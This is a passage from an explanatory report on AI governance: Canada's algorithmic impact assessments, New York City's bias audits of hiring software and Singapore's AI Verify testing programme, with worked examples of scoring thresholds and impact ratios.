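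Companies that had signed the code scored 11.2 points higher on the index than the others, but this is poor evidence that the code or the law made them more open. Without IBM, which scored far above every other company, the gap shrinks to about 4 points. The code also appeared halfway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues believe it did not influence how much companies disclosed. Mistral, the only EU-based company on the list, scored lowest among those that signed the whole code.

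Any effect should appear first in the training data scores, where companies had the most room to improve. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the properties of their data in 2025. Wan and colleagues have matched their questions to the EU's template so that the next edition can measure any change.

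## Canada's algorithmic impact assessment

Canada's federal government has written a rule for itself as a deployer, whereas the EU's documentation rules apply mostly to companies that build models. Since April 2020, federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before using software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. Like the ethics reviews at Stanford and Microsoft, the assessment is a condition of approval, but it relies mostly on a fixed formula instead of a panel's judgment. A department's answers produce a score, which determines the safeguards it must add.

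### Which decisions the directive covers

The duty comes from the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that sets management rules for federal departments. The secretariat launched the directive in March 2019, gave departments about a year to prepare, and has amended it three times, most recently on 24 June 2025.

The directive covers administrative decisions, which are official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing a benefit application, admitting someone to the country, hiring a civil servant and investigating a person's conduct. A system can be in scope even if a human makes the final decision. For example, a department must assess software that summarises an applicant's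 file for an officer who then decides on eligibility. Software that doesn't use AI can also be in scope, since hand-written rules can replace an official's judgement. A program that only checks whether an applicant has turned 18, as a regulation requires, is exempt because the check involves no judgement.

One senior official is responsible, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. The department should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch. It publishes the second version on a government website in English and French, and must update it when the system's functions change. The directive also requires the department to test the system for bias, tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system meets its goals.

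Ignoring these requirements carries no fixed penalty. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that the secretariat serves, can take any measure it considers appropriate under the law on public finances. Mabkhout's French-language legal analysis points out that such directives are not truly legally binding, although they guide how officials use their discretion. Enforcement therefore depends largely on one part of the government pressuring another.

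### How the answers become a score

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage the risks. An earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The risk questions cover, for example, whether the algorithm keeps learning in use and whether officials can reverse a wrong decision. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and fair procedure.

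Suppose that a department plans to use software that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends approval or refusal. Its scores might look like this:

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points | The benefit software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
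| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 90 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 57 |
| Mitigation score | 41 | 77 | 61 |

The raw impact score is 90 out of 169, or 53% of the maximum. That puts the software at Level III, the second highest of four levels. A department's score is reduced by 15% only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. This department earned 61 out of 77, or 79.2%, so it gets no reduction.

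Now suppose that the department improves its consultation and earns one more point. It has 62 ÷ 77 = 80.5% of the mitigation points, and its score becomes

90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%.

The software is now at Level II. The table below lists the main duties at each level in the April 2023 text of the directive. In the current version, the type of expert review and how much humans are involved still depend on the level.

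| Level | Score | Expert review | Public notice | Final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | The system may make it | None |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert | A plain-language notice | The system may make it | None |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert | A notice and a description of how the system works | A human must make it | The department's most senior civil servant |
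| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | At least two experts | As for Level III | A human must make it | The Treasury Board |

One extra mitigation point has therefore removed the requirement that a human make the final decision about a disabled person's benefit. The department also no longer has to get its top civil servant's approval or send staff on training courses. It must still give applicants a plain-language explanation of any refusal.

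Any formula with cut-offs will produce some results like this, and most projects are too far from a boundary for the reduction to matter. At Level III, only projects with a raw score below about 59% can drop a level. But the people who complete the questionnaire can see how the scoring works, so those with 61 points may be tempted to look for one more.

Other features of the scoring are harder to defend. Data can add more points (55) than impact can (52). Severe consequences alone cannot bring a system up to Level III. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision type, but no points elsewhere, would have 60 points out of 169, or 36%, and would count as having a moderate impact. Such a system is unlikely in practice, because software that seriously harms people usually also handles their personal information, which adds points.

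Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 67 points (87%) and get the full reduction. A benefits office with excellent audit trails and privacy controls could therefore be treated as having managed its risks well without ever speaking to a disabled applicant.

Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since a department shouldn't get credit for a safeguard it is unsure about. But for risk questions, it gives a team that hasn't looked into a danger a lower score than a team that has found one. The second assessment, just before launch, should catch some of these gaps if someone has found the answers by then.

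The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps to manage employment insurance work run to 20 pages and place the system at the lowest impact level. The system had a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which would be 18% and 38% of the current maximums. It needed no expert review or public notice. Extra safeguards would not have changed its level because its score was already so low, so the department had no scoring incentive to add them.

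### How many assessments exist

*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* (The Conversation, 2024) counted only 18 published assessments. The World Privacy Forum, a research group that interviewed the officials in charge of the questionnaire, put the number at 22 in August 2024. That is about five a year since the requirement began, although the directive covers roughly 97 institutions.

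The number of AI systems in the government is much larger. In November 2025 it published its first register of them, which Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed in full. They found 409 systems at 42 institutions. Dividing 22 by 409 gives about 5%, but this is not a compliance rate. The register is more than a year newer than the count of assessments, and a system on it can lack a published assessment for several legitimate reasons:

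- The institution is exempt. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is outside the directive because of the law that created it.
- The system is old. The directive covers systems from before April 2020 only if a department has significantly changed them since.
- The system plays no part in an administrative decision. Spam filters are exempt, and so are chatbots that direct the public to government web pages.
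- The system is not yet in use. A pilot that affects real clients counts, but a trial on sample data does not.
- The system serves national security. The secretariat encourages departments to meet as many of the requirements as they safely can.
- The department has obtained an exception from a government review board.

Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use. These systems can still be in scope, because a tool that only civil servants see, such as one that scores visa applications for an immigration officer, can affect outsiders. Decisions about the government's own employees and job applicants also count. Some of the remaining 14%, or about 57 systems, may only answer general questions from the public, so that figure is not a reliable estimate of the number in scope.

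The register can also miss systems that need an assessment, because it lists AI systems and the directive also covers software without AI. The fields that Das and colleagues list include each system's users, developer, data sources and status, but not whether the directive applies to it. If the government added that field, with a link to the assessment or a reason for its absence, anyone could quickly calculate the compliance rate.

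Five assessments a year looks low, even without a proper rate. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of them came from the immigration department, so the other institutions together had published only about a dozen in more than four years, although they include departments that pay benefits, issue permits and hire staff. The more likely explanation seems to be that at least some departments have skipped the assessment or wrongly decided that they didn't need one, though they may instead automate few decisions or use mostly older systems.

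The government may not have had a complete list of its own systems either. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled the register from existing sources, including published assessments, answers to questions in Parliament and access-to-information requests from the public. Das and colleagues also cite earlier work by Redden, who used information requests to trace how Canadian public bodies adopted data systems. Fragmented records made such systems difficult to follow.

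### Whether assessments change systems

Counting assessments measures only uptake. To find out whether they change anything, a researcher would want to compare the assessment from the design phase with the one from just before launch. If the first showed that nobody had tested the benefit software on applicants with rare conditions, and the second recorded such a test, the questionnaire might be part of the reason. But the secretariat tells departments to publish only the second, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team changed its plans or only described what it had always intended to do.

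Releasing both versions would take almost no effort. At Stanford, a similar comparison between applicants' statements and the panel's comments produced some of the better evidence on ethics review. Departments might respond by writing a more guarded first version, but the public would still see more than it can now.

There seems to be no published case of the questionnaire stopping a federal project. Such cases are unlikely because no score rules a system out. A project with the maximum of 169 points would be at Level IV and could still go ahead with the Treasury Board's approval. The published record would not include projects that departments dropped before publishing an assessment.

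The World Privacy Forum reports that assessments improve when people from several disciplines complete them together. The secretariat also advises involving lawyers, privacy officials and diversity specialists. The finding is plausible because few programmers or lawyers know both whether applicants can appeal against a refusal and how a model handles missing data.

Expert review, required from Level II upwards, is the main outside check on what a department writes. The department chooses the reviewer, who may be an academic, someone from another public body or a contractor it pays. In its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat expects reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and recommends involving people from affected groups where possible. The secretariat released the guide only in January 2025, almost five years after review became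 mandatory, so earlier reviewers had no common procedure. The department must publish the review, or a summary of it, before launch, but the 2023 directive doesn't require it to follow the reviewer's advice.

The register doesn't fill the gaps in the assessments. Das and colleagues argue that its entries present AI systems as reliable tools and reveal little about how staff use discretion, are trained or handle uncertainty when using them. They studied the entries rather than the systems, so staff may have had training that an entry doesn't mention. By comparison, the questionnaire is useful because it at least requires a department to describe how people can contest a decision and how long the effects of a mistake would last.

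### What the government's own reviews found

The directive requires the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to review it every two years. In 2022, in the first consultation for the third review, the secretariat received 20 submissions, most of them supportive. Participants wanted a public register of automated systems, stronger oversight, and better assessments that were easier to find. They also asked the secretariat to examine whether the existing requirements worked. The register came out three years later, but no public study of whether the requirements work seems to have followed.

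The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* listed when departments should publish their assessments among the issues to settle. The text that came into force in April 2023 requires them to publish before a system goes into use, because the public can hardly influence a system that is already making decisions. But the secretariat sets no minimum period between publication and launch, so a department could publish its assessment the day before it starts using the system.

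The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) made increasing and verifying compliance an explicit goal, which suggests that the secretariat wasn't satisfied with the level of compliance or its ability to verify it. The review proposed that the responsible official sign a summary of how each system meets the requirements and submit it before launch. The secretariat would then publish a yearly overview. A signature wouldn't guarantee that the summary was accurate, but it would make it harder for the official to claim later that they hadn't been told about the requirements.

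Another proposal would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every occasion on which staff overrule a system, and use these records to correct faults. This could be more useful than adding questions to the questionnaire, because officials can only predict how the benefit software will behave before it launches. If caseworkers later overrule a third of its refusals, the department will know how often its staff disagree with the software. A low figure would be harder to interpret, since busy caseworkers may accept whatever the software recommends.

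The secretariat also suggested listing unacceptable uses, such as police action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime. The list would have prohibited some uses, which the scoring system never does. The secretariat also proposed ending the exemption for bodies such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. Another proposal would have reduced openness by dropping the duty to release government-owned source code, on the grounds that this duty no longer applied to other federal software.

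Officials discussed the proposals in December 2024 with academics, unions, civil society groups, civil servants and industry. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ce que nous avons entendu*, the French version of its consultation report, records five sessions, more than 60 survey responses and over 200 further comments.

According to the government's summary, the June 2025 amendments increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable, improved testing and monitoring, and added more detailed questions about systems and their impacts. Under the current instructions, departments must approve, review and update their assessments, as the secretariat had proposed. The summary does not mention a list of banned uses.

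### Similar duties in Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom requires disclosure but doesn't score tools. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, a department publishes a record of what a tool does, why it uses the tool, how the tool affects decisions and what risks it has considered. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public, so a British department would have to record a chatbot that a Canadian one could leave unassessed. But a worrying record, such as one showing that software recommends refusals, doesn't trigger any further duty. In Canada, a Level III score would require a human to make the decision.

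The EU's AI Act will introduce a legal duty with wider reach. Before first using certain high-risk AI systems, public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must assess how the systems could affect people's fundamental rights, under Article 27. They must describe who may suffer harm, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then notify a regulator.

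*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, argues that meaningful implementation will need more than a form. CECU wants people to be able to challenge an assessment's results, authorities to check the documents before harm occurs, and public participation to be funded. Letting people challenge an assessment would go beyond the Canadian directive, which lets them challenge a decision about them but not the assessment behind it. Participation costs money because someone has to find the affected people, explain the system to them and often pay for their time.

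European deployers were due to start the assessments under Article 27 in August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems. Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Matheson. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Shumaker. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. *Regulatory Watch Wednesday* (2026) reported these dates when members of Parliament first backed them in March. The Article 27 assessments follow the December 2027 date. In 2025, Colorado also postponed the start of its 2024 law, which included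 impact assessments for private companies, before any company had to comply.

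## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Colorado and the European Union have postponed their rules for private companies, but New York City's have applied since July 2023. Employers there may use certain kinds of software to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city's law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must publish the audit results, but the law does not require the software to pass.

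### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output about a candidate, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, limited that phrase to three situations in its final rule:

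1. The employer relies on the output alone.
2. The output counts for more than any other single criterion.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

The second situation leaves employers a lot of room to avoid an audit. Suppose a bank gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and the recruiter's opinion and the candidate's experience 30% each. The law covers the software because its score has the largest weight. If the bank lowers that weight to 33% and gives the recruiter's opinion 34% and experience 33%, it no longer needs an audit, although it will probably interview nearly the same people.

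Software is also exempt if people choose all of its inputs and weights themselves. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that the exemption covers even software whose weights somebody set by hand to discriminate, though other laws forbid such discrimination.

The law covers early screening as well as the final decision. It does not cover searching a database of CVs for people to invite to apply, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

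### What an employer has to do

The auditor must not have built, sold or used the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer is responsible for making sure the audit has been done.

The employer then posts a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. It doesn't have to send a copy to the city. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have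 to provide one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days). One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether the fine also applied to each candidate.

None of these duties depends on the result of the audit, so the audit is an approval condition that any result satisfies. According to the agency's guidance, Local Law 144 requires no particular action if an audit suggests discrimination. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but a different city body, the Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints.

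The law otherwise relies on publicity. In theory, applicants will avoid employers that use biased software, so employers will look for fairer products and vendors will have to supply them. Model cards depend on a similar theory about customers, but a customer usually has several models to choose from, while an applicant who needs a job may have only one opening.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

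Suppose that an employer's software selects 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women for interview. The selection rates are

120 ÷ 400 = 30% for men and 60 ÷ 300 = 20% for women.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For women it is

20% ÷ 30% = 0.67.

The ratio for men is 1 by definition. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign. This software would have had to select 72 women instead of 60 to reach 0.8.

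The rule comes from federal guidelines and is only a rule of thumb. An employer with a lower ratio may be acting legally if it can justify its method, for instance because the job requires the skill a test measures, and an employer with a higher ratio can still lose a discrimination case. The impact ratio also does not account for who is qualified, as in the earlier example of fairness testing.

Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The categories in the city's worked example produce 23 ratios, some based on very few people. In that example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, or 41.2%. White men have the highest rate, at 52.2%, so the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. Selecting one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90.

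To limit such accidents, auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must report its numbers and explain the omission. The 17 women in the example are 0.7% of the applicants. The rule is statistically reasonable, but the smallest groups may never get a ratio. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The law does not require figures on age or disability.

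### How medians and pooled data hide differences

Many tools give each candidate a score, and the employer decides what score is high enough. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scores above it. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the impact ratio.

The median works badly when an employer interviews only the top candidates. Here is an invented example with 200 applicants, in which the employer interviews the 40 with the highest scores:

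| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 50% ÷ 50% = 1.00 |
| Scored high enough for an interview | 30 | 10 | 10% ÷ 30% = 0.33 |

The employer would publish the ratio of 1.00. Using the median as the cut-off can also exaggerate a problem when the groups differ around the middle of the range but have equal shares of the highest scores. A single standard cut-off is convenient when many employers use the same product with different cut-offs, but *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors also report gaps at other cut-offs, chosen to reflect how employers use the scores.

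Employers may also share an audit that combines their data. Suppose one company's software selects 200 of 400 men and 200 of 400 women, while the same software at a second company selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The second company's impact ratio is 0.4. Together, the two companies selected 250 of 500 men and 220 of 500 women, for a ratio of 44% ÷ 50% = 0.88. Both can publish that figure if both contributed their data. The rule also lets an employer that has never used the tool rely entirely on other employers' results.

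Gerchick and colleagues found signs of such pooling. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on products from HireVue, a maker of hiring software, seem to include some of the same results. The law allows this, but a reader often cannot tell how much of an employer's own data is in its audit.

### What 155 student investigators found

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. They searched as keen job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Wright and colleagues then checked the students' findings.

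| Employers | Number | Had posted an audit | Had posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 for an audit. Some employers had put the information in a page footer or among diversity statements and financial reports. An ordinary applicant, who may not know the audits exist, would probably do worse.

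These percentages could be too low because the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email. They could also be too high, because the researchers had added employers already known to have published audits to the list from which they drew their sample. Most of the other employers on the list had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

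The study can't show how many of the 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer may use no such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. It may also be unaware of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have a completed audit that it prefers to keep private. Only some of these are violations, and outsiders can't tell which one applies, so the study can't count the employers that should have complied. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

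Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, since a company can receive applications through a website without using software to score them. But each employer decides for itself whether its software is exempt, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

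One employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer, in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool. Companies can have good reasons to comply voluntarily, such as caution or reputation, so a count of published audits may include employers outside the law's scope.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. More than 98% of those companies use software to handle applications, but much of it may fall outside the law, so these two figures don't show what share of companies comply.

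Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This looks much worse than the result of the student investigation by Wright and colleagues, where nine of the 386 impact ratios in 13 different audit reports were below 0.8.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, several of them for small groups, so even a fair tool may have one low ratio by chance. None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing men and women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four fifths of the White rate. The rest showed no clear pattern. The 53% figure is therefore weak evidence that half of these tools discriminate, and better evidence that some companies publish their audits despite a low ratio.

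Missing data is a bigger problem than the choice of threshold. Applicants do not always state their race or sex, and the agency forbids auditors from guessing it. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several, far more applicants lacked it than had provided it.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

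*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

If all the unknown applicants belong to the group, its selection rate is at the lower limit when the software rejected them all and at the upper limit when it selected them all. In the earlier example, the software selected 60 of 300 women. With 100 additional applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could range from 60 ÷ 400 = 15% to 160 ÷ 400 = 40%. If the men's rate stays at 30%, the impact ratio could range from 0.5 to 1.33.

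By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

An auditor may use "test data" instead of data from real applicants when an employer has too little, and 16% of the reports did so. The city sets no standards for test data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will show roughly equal treatment of large groups even if the software treats real applicants unequally.

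Other faults were clearer breaches of the rules. The summary should give the date when the employer began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it for 86% of the audits. At least one impact ratio was above 1 in 54% of the audits, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

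Two members of the team work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, and the team wants stricter audit laws. But the team has published its data and code, so anyone can check these counts.

### Why employers and auditors find the law difficult

An employer that publishes a low impact ratio may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue it, and Local Law 144 offers no protection against this. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is less risky than helping a plaintiff. They also report that several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule.

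Auditors know more about unpublished audits than anyone else, so their testimony here is valuable. But they also sell audits, and they would benefit if people believed that most tools need one.

Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case could cost much more than the city's fines. The one settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was for $365,000, less than the theoretical maximum fine for a year. But few employers would expect to pay the maximum, and a lawsuit also brings legal fees and bad publicity.

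Employers have practical complaints too. The law places the duty on them, but most rent the software from a vendor that holds the model and often the data. The city had little choice, because many vendors are outside its jurisdiction. Employers also can't make applicants state their race. While the rule was being drafted, one commenter asked the agency for more examples of exempt software (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2022). The request was fair, because the definition determines which software the law covers.

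Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023 and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers identified four roles that auditors played. These roles matter because an auditor who also advises a client on improving its software may be more useful to the client but less independent.

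They also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Some of the researchers had taken part in the public consultation on the rule, so they were not neutral about its outcome. The interviews also took place in the law's first six months, when everyone involved was still learning. Even so, 23 employers told Wright and colleagues that the law did not apply to them, which is consistent with this account.

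### Enforcement up to November 2026

The city relied mostly on complaints to find violations. Its guidance asks anyone who complains to name the tool, but a candidate who never received a notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency, so the low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

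The agency had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Some of the 17 may be debatable, but the agency had made its judgements without using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, also lists incomplete documentation among the failings. DCI carries out many of these bias audits and stands to gain customers if enforcement improves.

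The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and write down its procedures. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This last step could help the most, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use the software can judge whether the law covers it. Inspectors who check only published audits will miss employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt.

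The agency's commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior federal consumer protection official, has since made enforcing existing laws central to the city's AI strategy, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement. It describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Law firms can benefit when clients worry about enforcement, but the agency does have more money and staff. It also polices consumer prices, subscriptions and chatbots, so it is hard to predict how much of this effort will go into bias audits.

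Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal ban on discrimination at work, approved withdrawing them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026).

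New York's audits can continue without the guidelines, because the city's rule contains its own formula for the impact ratio. But the law's categories of race and sex come from a workforce report that large employers had to file with the federal commission, and the commission voted in December to drop that requirement, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The city may have to write its own list of categories.

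These changes might make employers less afraid to publish, since the federal commission is now unlikely to pursue them over a low ratio. But Allen and Timko report in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* that New York is one of four states that recently wrote liability for unequal outcomes into state law. An employer in the city can still face a claim based on the figures it publishes.

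### Whether employers changed or dropped their tools

There seems to be no published case of an employer changing its hiring software because of a bad audit. The clearest change of any kind comes from a company that told Wright and colleagues it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The company was responding to the audit requirement rather than to any audit's findings.

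The company's hiring did not necessarily become fairer, either. If recruiters now read the applications themselves, they may discriminate more or less than the software did, and no law requires an audit of recruiters.

A second employer published an audit with impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took the audit down. It may have stopped using the tool in the city, or kept using it and hidden the result. The employer did not reply to the researchers' questions.

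Other employers may have changed how they use their software, or just how they describe its use, so that the law no longer applied. A recruiter who used to reject everyone with a low score might now read those applications, which could be an improvement, but a new description alone would not help applicants. Outsiders can't tell which change an employer made, and both count as null compliance.

The published audits give little evidence of whether tools improve from year to year. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report, and most gave no version number, so a better ratio could reflect different applicants instead of better software. Some employers had also overwritten the earlier audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Even a complete series would not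 capture fixes made before the first audit, when vendors have good reason to make them.

Wright and colleagues are cautiously hopeful about the law. They think it is most likely to work by making employers pause, measure their results and discuss whether they need the software at all. This is plausible, and such discussions would not appear in public records. But the researchers' evidence for it is what a few employers told them.

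Both teams would require employers to submit audits to a public register, and Wright and colleagues would also set a minimum impact ratio. A minimum would give audit results consequences, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to pick favourable data, which the current rules make fairly easy. Wright and colleagues would also have the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. This proposal has fewer drawbacks, and an inspector would need to show only that an employer used such software without an audit.

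## Singapore's AI Verify and its trials of third-party testing

Singapore's government offers companies a wide range of voluntary AI tests, whereas New York City requires employers to commission one narrow test of their hiring software. Singapore's main tool is AI Verify, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched as a trial version in May 2022. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary that IMDA set up in 2023, has since helped outside firms test 30 AI applications.

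### Process checks and software tests

AI Verify starts from 11 principles, such as transparency, safety and accountability. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* turns these into 106 checks, ranging from 17 for safety to one for explainability. Each check links a desired outcome to a process and to evidence of that process. For example, one outcome under transparency is that users learn about a system's purpose, limits and risks. The process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. A company with such a policy could pass this check even if its customers don't understand its website.

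The other half of AI Verify is software that tests the model itself. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), it measures fairness, explainability and robustness, which is how well a model performs on altered or unusual inputs. The company loads its model and a test dataset, and the software combines the results with the process checks in one report. For the other eight principles, the company's documents are the only evidence available to a reader. The company can run the tests and process checks itself or bring in an independent assessor.

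This software was built for models that predict or classify. For language models, the AI Verify Foundation offers Project Moonshot, a free toolkit that developers can connect to a model or a finished application. It runs benchmarks, which the foundation likens to "exam questions", and supports red teaming, in which people or software try to provoke bad answers. Each benchmark needs a grader, and for one safety benchmark IMDA chose the grading model that wrongly accepted the fewest unacceptable answers, according to its voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

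It is hard to tell how many companies use Moonshot. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed 308 bookmarks and 59 developer copies in early 2026. Both counts are modest, but a company can download the toolkit without adding to either.

### Testing one chatbot from start to finish

Fourtitude, a technology company, has built a chatbot called Assure.ai to answer the public's questions for businesses and government agencies, such as how to pay a bill. A filter screens each question, a search component finds relevant passages in the client's documents, and Anthropic's Claude model writes the answer. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes how AIDX Tech, a Singaporean testing firm, tested it:

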